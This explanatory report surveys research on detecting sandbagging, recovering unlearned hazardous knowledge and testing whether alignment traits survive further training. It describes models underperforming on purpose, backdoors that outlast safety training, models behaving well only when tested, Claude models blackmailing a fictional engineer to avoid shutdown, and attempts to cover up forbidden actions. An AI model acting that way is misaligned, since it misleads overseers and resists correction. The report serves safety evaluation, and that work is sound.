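Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In practice, an evaluator has to decide whether a model that scores higher after training had been sandbagging or has learned something new. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two competing teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the experiment with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

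A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging and on which tests. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion weights, and learned to imitate a Llama model with 8 billion. Cedar imitated the smaller model on a broad range of tests unless the prompt began with a string of meaningless tokens. Oak did so only on capture-the-flag hacking puzzles, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. It performed normally when the indentation was two spaces.

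The other three models were honest but looked suspicious. One overused double negatives, and another switched between languages while reasoning. The third was the 8-billion-weight Llama itself, padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a larger model doing badly.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but was not allowed to train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. The detectors that read activations had flagged Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result. It had some reason to be cautious, since double negatives also set off the detectors. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites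 evidence that such detectors vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it took one correct answer from a stronger model, fine-tuned the model being tested on that answer many times, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team's estimated probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, but the team still got only two models right. It had no time to train any model on a hacking puzzle, and its estimate for Oak fell from 93% to 49%.

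After the game, the researchers ran the training that the blue team had missed. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The password raises it by only 13, so sandbagging can't explain the remaining 22 or so. Either the training brought out ability that the model didn't show even with the password, or it taught the model something new.

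Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on GPQA, the science exam, and the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 10 points on a reasoning test. After one demonstration of noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%. The computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training on the test's own task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, so an evaluator who only needs a reliable score can train every model this way without working out which ones were sandbagging. But a developer would still want to know whether its model had been deceiving it, which the recovered score can't establish for certain.

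*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether models are willing to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. Testers give models harmless data-analysis questions but tell them that the test measures whether they could falsify research, and that a high score will lead to training that damages their abilities. A deliberately low score shows that a model is willing to sandbag, but it doesn't reveal any particular hidden ability.

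### Weaker kinds of training

Training on anything other than the test itself helped the blue team much less. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak sandbagged only on hacking, and training it on other subjects didn't improve its hacking score. For example, training on a demonstration from a reasoning test raised Oak's score on that test by 7 points but didn't raise its hacking score.

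Training the models to stop refusing also failed. Refusals fell almost to zero, but test scores generally dropped. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025), had unlocked models this way, but Taylor and colleagues suggest that those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. If so, a developer that tests a helpful-only model, as in the first stage of the gpt-oss study, shouldn't assume that removing refusals also removes sandbagging.

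Another method changes the weights without any training. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to a normal model's weights only makes it worse, while a sandbagging model often improves before it gets worse, perhaps because the noise damages the hiding before the ability. Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect. On tasks where their models sandbagged, the best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the score without noise, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where the models performed well. The figure was typically about 2 for models that were only instructed to sandbag, so the method may work only against shallow sandbagging.

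The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* lists ten methods. Of those the blue team used, fine-tuning on the test's own task was the most effective. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one blue team and two sandbagging models in the main game, both based on the same Llama model.

### Sixty-five models with suppressed biology

Che and colleagues ran a larger study, on knowledge hidden by unlearning. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of biology that someone could misuse. They saved eight versions from each method at different points in training and added the public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

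The researchers attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal values, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used only Wikipedia text, and the other two used biology papers.

The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, for the best version from four of the eight methods.

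| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Before fine-tuning, all four methods seemed to have removed nearly all of the ability. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples restored most of it for three of them within 16 steps. For six of eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR resisted fine-tuning best, but the models it was applied to could barely write fluent text.

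Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. They used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompts. Colleagues at AISI then ran a prompt attack they had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

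The team also used the results of four attacks to predict how well the most effective prompt attack, which was not among the four, would work on each model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that the predictions accounted for, about 59% and 69%. Tampering attacks therefore added some predictive information, but most of the total was already available from prompt attacks.

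This evidence is narrower than it looks, because all 65 models derive from one model with 8 billion weights. Of the 65, 64 are snapshots from only eight training methods, so neighbouring snapshots probably have much in common. Che and colleagues repeated the work on nine models with different refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

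A cautious estimate can also be much too pessimistic. For Representation Rerouting, the best tampering attack reached 66% but the best prompt reached only 28%, so the higher figure may greatly overstate what users can extract through a chat window. It is a better guide to how much knowledge remains in the weights, but only if the biology papers used for fine-tuning didn't add that knowledge.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

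*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting an ability if it only increases the reliability of behaviour the model could already reach, and as creating one if it extends what the model can do. The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, contrary to the view that the first elicits and the second creates. A higher score doesn't show which one happened.

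The distinction matters for safety because an attacker may need far less to unlock an ability than to teach it.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an extreme example. To test whether a model could recognise the year 2024 as a signal to start misbehaving, an evaluator might train it directly on that task. The training would probably succeed even with GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, so success would show only that the task is easy to learn.

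### Training on some facts and testing on others

One way to rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the answers is to leave them out of the training examples. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts that are hard to guess from one another. For instance, knowing the year of one historical event is almost no help in guessing the exact year of an unrelated one. If a model that has been through unlearning is trained on some of the suppressed facts and then recalls the others too, the others must still have been in its weights.

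They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Three of their sets of questions covered knowledge from pre-training: the years of 20th-century events, a selection of school and university subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They divided each set into five groups of 157, retrained the unlearned model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They then compared it with the original model after the same retraining:

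$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's score after retraining}}{\text{original model's score after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other abilities mostly intact, so most of the knowledge had survived. The rate slightly overstates how much survived, because a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

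To check the method, the researchers invented names and gave them random years of birth, which no model could have already known. They took a model that had never seen this data, trained it on four groups of the names and years, and tested it on a fifth. It scored at most 31.2%, close to guessing, so the training taught it almost nothing about the test questions.

They also built a difficult case, in which they taught a model people's birthdays until it scored 98%, then trained it to hide some of them. They changed only the earlier layers of the network to teach the birthdays and only the later layers to add the hiding, so the facts must still have been there. The score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its score on the other hidden ones to 83%.

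Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the method doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practice on one problem helps with the next. They also acknowledge that it could miss knowledge if a model hid each fact separately, so that recovering one didn't help recover the others.

Results from artificial facts may not carry over to real ones, either. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied ordinary unlearning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing would give at least 25%, so little of the knowledge came back. The same methods failed to remove facts learned in pre-training. A developer who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts could easily conclude, wrongly, that it also works on those.

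Keeping training and test material separate can also make an evaluator miss selective sandbagging. Redwood Research describes a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is among the test tasks, then the training includes no task on which the model sandbags. Oak behaved this way with its hacking puzzles. Deeb and Roger's design partly avoids this problem by taking both sets of facts from the same field, since a model that hides its knowledge of a field would probably hide facts in both sets. When testing skills, evaluators have to risk either teaching the model the skill or missing what it hides.

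### Training a model that lacks the ability

When fine-tuning might teach a model something new, evaluators can measure how much it teaches by giving the same training to a control model that lacks the ability. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator suspects that a model is hiding knowledge of a branch of chemistry. The model and the control both score 30% on a chemistry test, then train on the same 50 examples.

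| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Control model | 30% | 45% | 15 points |

If $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the suspect's scores before and after training, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the control's, the estimate of the hidden ability is the difference between the two gains:

$$(S_1-S_0)-(C_1-C_0)=40-15=25\text{ points}$$

The control gained 15 points although it had no hidden ability, so 15 points of the suspect's gain probably came from learning the chemistry in the examples or the format of the test. The other 25 points suggest that the suspect was more capable than its original score indicated. If the control had risen to 68%, the estimate of hidden ability would have been only 2 points, and the suspect's large gain would have been no reason for suspicion.

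The calculation uses four scores, each with its own sampling error. With 200 test questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so an estimate of 25 points is clearly above zero, but an estimate of 10 could be due to sampling error. Repeating the training with different random seeds would also show how much the gains vary by chance.

The calculation assumes that the control learns as fast as the suspect, which is often doubtful. The blue team's trusted model had 8 billion weights, while the two sandbagging models had 70 billion, and a larger model may learn more from the same examples. An evaluator could check by training the control and the suspect on a subject new to both, such as an invented language. If the suspect gained 8 points more than the control, the evaluator could reasonably subtract 8 from the estimate of 25, leaving 17.

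The best control would be an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the relevant material. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained to study biological knowledge come close, since they differ from an unfiltered model mainly in the missing data. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, whereas most of Che and colleagues' unlearned models recovered the suppressed ability within 16 steps. The two experiments used different models and settings, so the comparison isn't properly controlled, but it still makes it unlikely that 16 steps taught the unlearned models most of the ability they showed afterward.

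Few evaluators of a commercial model will have such a twin, because only the developer could make one and pre-training a large model twice would be very expensive. An earlier or smaller model from the same family is more realistic, but the two models may not learn equally well from fine-tuning.

### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Another clue is how much information the model takes from the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure it in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its surprise at seeing that answer is $-\log_2 p$. A model that guesses among four options gives the right one a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. The measure, excess description length (EDL), is

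$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th training answer just before training on it, $n$ is the number of examples, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the model's average loss on new questions after training. Subtracting the second term removes the loss that remains after training, which leaves what the model learned and can use on new questions. If the training answers are random, EDL is about zero, because memorising them doesn't help with anything else.

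In another invented example, two models train on 100 multiple-choice questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per answer, and both finish at 0.1 bits on new questions. The first model already knows the subject and needs only one example to start showing it, so its surprise drops to 0.1 bits after the first question. Its total is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.1 = 10 leaves an EDL of 1.9 bits. The second model has to learn the subject, and its surprise falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1. Its total is about 105 bits, which leaves an EDL of about 95. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb about 50 times as much information from the training data.

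*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability in real models took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach the same performance. This held across tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes a related approach that limits how much of the model can change. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen numbers in a model closed up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. By comparison, the small LoRA example in the first section had about 98,000 trainable numbers for a single matrix. An ability that appears after such limited training was probably there before, because so few numbers can hold very little new knowledge.

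These measures can be misleading if evaluators don't choose the task carefully. A model's score rises early in training as it learns the required format, such as "The answer is X". This looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so evaluators should use the same one for every model they compare.

The amount of data needed to bring out an ability doesn't show on its own whether the model was hiding it. The locked MMLU models needed a few hundred examples, even though they had been built to have the ability. The models that played noughts and crosses needed only one, but all they had to do was copy a sequence of moves. The strongest case for a hidden ability would be a large gain from a few examples, on questions that those examples don't answer, with a much smaller gain in a comparable control model.

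### When fine-tuning finds nothing

Fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability even when the model has it. The demonstrations may be too weak, as with Llama-7B. The model may never produce a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward, or the training may leave out the one task on which the model sandbags. The model might also resist the training.

These possibilities make a negative result less informative, and a calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose that an evaluator sees a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and that fine-tuning never raises the score of a model without it. Let $q$ be the chance that fine-tuning reveals the ability if the model has it. After a failed attempt, the chance that the model has it anyway is

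$$\frac{0.1(1-q)}{0.1(1-q)+0.9}$$

If $q$ is 95%, this comes to about 0.6%, and the failed attempt is very reassuring. If the model can resist training and $q$ is only 40%, it comes to 6.3%, not far below the 10% that the evaluator started with. If resistance always succeeds, $q$ is zero and the evaluator learns nothing from a failed attempt. A positive result doesn't have this weakness, because a model that performs the task after training that couldn't have taught it must already have had the ability, whether or not it resisted.

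Evaluators can estimate $q$ by hiding an ability in a copy of the model and checking how often their training recovers it. Researchers made password-locked models for such checks, but Taylor and colleagues warn that these models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Their models learned a fixed rule about when to underperform, and may not have understood that they were sandbagging. The success rate on locked models therefore probably overestimates $q$ for a model that hides an ability deliberately.

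## Do honesty and other alignment traits survive further training?

Alignment traits are tendencies such as being honest, not sabotaging users' work and not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while seeming to cooperate). Some traits, both good and bad, that developers or researchers trained into a model have lasted through later training. But in most of the experiments that show this, the later training was meant either to improve safety or to do damage. There is much less evidence about what happens when a developer trains a well-behaved model to be more capable.

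### Why traits are harder to retest than refusals

Evaluators can count refusals, but they have no agreed way to score honesty. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, compared how OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 ranked on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The tests do share something, since that correlation is higher than chance would produce and a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, but a model's rank on one test usually did little to predict its rank on another.

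Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, point to public benchmarks for particular failures, such as MASK, which tests for deception. They used such benchmarks to guide AI agents that devised new training methods, and the best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not optimised for. An evaluator can use a benchmark like MASK to test for one form of dishonesty before and after fine-tuning, but a claim about honesty in general would need many such tests.

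Asking a model about its values isn't a reliable way to check whether they survived further training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released to the public.

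A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then adjusted the model's internal activations to make it less aware of being in a test. Kutasov and colleagues suggest the rate may also have been low because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas much like those in one of its tests. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. A perfect score could therefore reflect good character, recognition of the test or training on similar dilemmas.

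Reading a model's written reasoning used to help settle such questions, but it is becoming less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

Finally, some traits matter only in a model capable enough to act on them. A model that can't find its way around a company's network can't sabotage it, so its clean record shows little about what it would do if it could. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, November 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A year later, Lindsey listed real incidents involving Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

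### A planted trait that outlasted safety training

The best-known early experiment on whether traits survive further training used a bad trait. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model behave harmfully when a particular trigger appears in its input and normally otherwise. They then tried to remove the harmful behaviour with ordinary safety training.

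According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning from human ratings reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model on them, sometimes made matters worse. The models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well for the testers while the backdoor remained.

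The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment shows that a deceptive trait can last, not that models develop one on their own. The result also doesn't fully apply to traits that developers want. Safety training that never includes the trigger puts little pressure on a model's behavior when the trigger appears. Honesty has no trigger and has to hold in nearly every conversation, so almost any further training could affect it.

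### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task could change its behaviour on many unrelated ones, an effect they called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to claim that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises the result as a rise in misaligned answers on unrelated tasks from 0% to about 20%. It also cites a study in which honest behaviour fell by more than 20% when misaligned examples made up 1% of the training data.

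This goes beyond the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, because the model produced harmful views that nobody had asked for. It also complicates any stress test that uses harmful data, because the evaluator may give the model a generally bad character while trying to measure one specific weakness.

Later training can hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models with emergent misalignment on increasing amounts of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misalignment on standard tests fell as the amount of good data grew. But even after the largest amount, the models were still misaligned when the researchers added instructions that set up a coding task similar to the original harmful training. The pattern was the same with two different sources of good data.

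This result is probably more useful to an evaluator than *Sleeper Agents*, because nobody designed the trigger; it arose from the subject of the bad training data. A retest should therefore include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, as well as the usual questions.

Even training with no obvious moral content can shift a model's tendencies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested consistency training, which pushes a model to give consistent answers, on models that already had bad traits. The rate of misaligned behaviour changed in every model, but scores on MMLU, a broad exam, and StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests, barely changed between the first and last pass through the data. A developer who checked only those scores could easily miss the shift. However, the versions of Mistral-7B averaged 24.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would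 give, so their behaviour may be weak evidence about a working assistant.

### Good traits under harmful fine-tuning

If the effects of bad training can spread beyond its subject, the effects of good training might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of the usual training mixture with realistic conversations in which the model earned rewards for showing 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual mixture alone, with the same amount of computing power.

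The trait model did better on 44 of 53 independently built alignment tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points overall. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. The tests it improved on included measures of scheming and deceptive tool use from the 2025 anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The gains depended on what the researchers rewarded. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten representative scores they checked improved significantly.

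They then fine-tuned the trait model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and did the same to an earlier model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in the earlier model | Fall in the trait model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
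| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the trait model. Its scores on the three general tests fell by an average of 0.26 less than the other model's.

The comparison does not establish the cause, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. The earlier model had neither the trait training nor the ordinary reinforcement learning, and any long run of reinforcement learning may make a model's behaviour harder to change. The obvious control was the existing comparison model, which had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the trait data. Fine-tuning it on the same bad medical advice would have shown how much the traits themselves contributed.

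### Do models drift back to their pre-training behaviour?

One theory predicts that alignment traits usually fade. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that further training tends to return a fine-tuned model to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, a tendency they call elasticity.

Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour when a developer tries to align it. Rebound means that the more deeply the developer aligns the model, the faster it returns to its original behaviour when later training pushes against the alignment.

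Their argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so the length of the code shows how well the model fits that text. Suppose that $D_1$ is the pre-training data, $D_2$ is the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ is a little new data. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the model's normalised compression rates for the first two, where lower means a better fit. Ji and colleagues derive

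$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The vertical bars mean the size of a dataset, and $\Theta$ means the two sides are equal to within a constant factor. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, new training worsens the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as it worsens the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on a stiff spring joined to a soft one, where the same force stretches the soft spring much further.

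The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, whereas developers train in stages, and that each dataset follows a particular statistical distribution. It also measures data only by volume, but a small set of examples used last in training, at a high learning rate, may matter far more than its size suggests.

The experiments give it some support. Ji and colleagues found that performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first and then much more slowly once a model was close to its pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data, which is discouraging if it continues at the scale of today's leading models. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), this line of work also found that training a model out of its alignment consistently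 produced lower training loss than training it into alignment, and that models that had seen more aligned data started out better but deteriorated faster on unaligned data.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) disputes that drift is the full explanation. Researchers fine-tuned a model on positive film reviews, then trained it the other way until its behaviour score returned to its starting value. The paper reports that the model still retained a trace of the positive reviews, which it should not have done if it had simply gone back to its original state. In one run, the original model's average log-probability for each token of the reviews was −3.000. After the reversal, it was −2.893 with 128 steps of positive training and −2.874 with 1,024 steps. After 1,024 steps and the reversal, the model therefore still gave each token about 13% more probability than the original had, taking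 a geometric average. Models given more of the initial positive training also relearned the positive behaviour faster.

A trait can therefore stop showing up in a test while leaving traces in the weights. This matters for stress tests because a little further training may restore either a good trait that seems lost or a bad trait that seems cured.

Rebound also fits poorly with the OpenAI result, where the model with more alignment training lost less of its good behaviour under harmful fine-tuning. The two results are hard to compare because the OpenAI models also differed in how much reinforcement learning they had received. For now, elasticity looks like a real tendency in some settings but a poor basis for predicting what will happen to a particular trait. The tone of a model's film reviews is also very different from its willingness to deceive its developer.

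### What Anthropic tested after its alignment training

Kutasov and colleagues offer a version of the drift idea that doesn't require further training. They studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their explanation is that the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and rarely covered situations where the model acts on its own with tools, so in those situations Claude fell back on what pre-training had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction.

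In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to resemble the tests, reduced bad behaviour significantly.

The choice of alignment data made a large difference. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation similar to those in the tests. The misalignment rate, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. A quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well with three million tokens, about 1/28 as much data. The model trained on advice also did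 best on a broader automated audit, so this method seems less likely to improve behavior only on the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues did check whether such gains persist through later training. They prepared four versions of a small Claude model:

- one with only general fine-tuning, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding
- one that first trained on documents about the constitution, then received the same general fine-tuning
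- one that trained on the documents, then on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour
- one that trained on the documents, then on questions about its values and beliefs.

All four versions then went through reinforcement learning, and the team repeated its tests during this training. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage to the end.

But the reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, which the researchers picked as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a head start lasts when later training pushes in the same direction. It does not test whether the advantage would survive months of rewards for writing working code or winning simulated negotiations.

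This also weakens one of Kutasov and colleagues' arguments. They conclude that neither faulty alignment training nor an unwanted side effect of capability training was the main cause of the blackmail, partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But improvement during harmlessness training is very weak evidence about the effects of capability training. They warn that developers are rapidly expanding capability training, and that standard safety data may not continue to generalise as well as it has. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

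Anthropic's more recent assessment is less optimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement from inside the company is not the result of a single experiment, but it agrees with the finding that training directly on a test improved the test score more than it improved the model. If a trait never spread beyond a few contexts, a retest in other contexts may seem to show that later training destroyed it.

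Earlier training also changes the effect of later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing their intended values before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. If a trait survives a particular kind of fine-tuning in one model, an evaluator can't assume it will survive in another, even if the two models behaved alike before the test.

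### Raising a model's capability, then testing it again

The most direct way to find out whether a trait holds in a more capable model is to make the model more capable. The test has four steps:

1. Measure the released model's traits and the abilities it would need to act badly.
2. Fine-tune a copy to raise those abilities, using data with no lessons about good or bad conduct.
3. Check that the abilities rose, on tasks similar to those in the trait tests.
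4. Repeat the trait tests.

Published examples are scarce, especially for scheming and sabotage. The closest is *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary assistants of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with versions trained to write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. Scores rose from 49.8% to 70.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 6.7% to 20.0% on a harder competition.

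The reasoning models came from three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one. The table gives averages for each.

| Measure | Ordinary assistants | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
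| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct moral verdicts on short cases | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to give such a verdict | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals on questions about events after training | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring honesty. A model can't know about events after its training data ends, so it should decline to answer questions about them. After reinforcement learning or distillation, the models declined less often and presumably guessed more. The figure for supervised fine-tuning is high, but those models also refused 73.6% of questions about earlier events, which they should have been able to answer, so the high figure isn't a sign of honesty.

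The low ethics score after supervised fine-tuning has a similar explanation. These models mostly refused to judge, which is a serious fault in a product but doesn't show that their moral judgement got worse. (The shares of correct answers and refusals add up to more than 100%, so the scoring must have counted some answers as both.)

The paper's summary makes the losses look more uniform than they were. It reports safety falling from 80% to 20%, moral accuracy from 59.1% to 25.7% and privacy protection from 77.6% to 17.3%, but the safety figures come from distilled models and the others from supervised fine-tuning. Distillation improved privacy. When given examples of how to protect personal details, the distilled models leaked them 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary assistants.

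Some of the pairs aren't before-and-after comparisons either. DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from a mathematics model, not from the general assistant that the study uses as its baseline. If a distilled model like this lacks a good behaviour that the baseline has, the model it was built from may have lacked it too.

Kini and colleagues also measured how far each model had moved from its baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

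$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]$$

$P$ is the reasoning model, $Q$ is the baseline, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from the reasoning model. The result is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as they diverge. On the ethics questions, the divergence was 410 for the model with supervised fine-tuning, 19 after reinforcement learning and 27 after distillation, the same order as the losses in accuracy. But on the toxicity prompts, reinforcement learning and distillation gave nearly the same divergence (346 and 357), although average toxicity rose by about 14 points for one group and under 3 for the other. Long answers also increase the divergence because they accumulate many small differences. A developer can use the measure to detect that a model has changed, but still has to run tests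 to find out what changed.

The OpenAI experiment raised capability and good traits together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that the trait model finished at 76.2% on GPQA, a science exam, and 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. The comparison model finished at 71.5% and 23.4%. Training for good traits therefore needn't reduce ability. But the trait data stayed in the training mixture throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the traits would last after developers stopped rewarding them.

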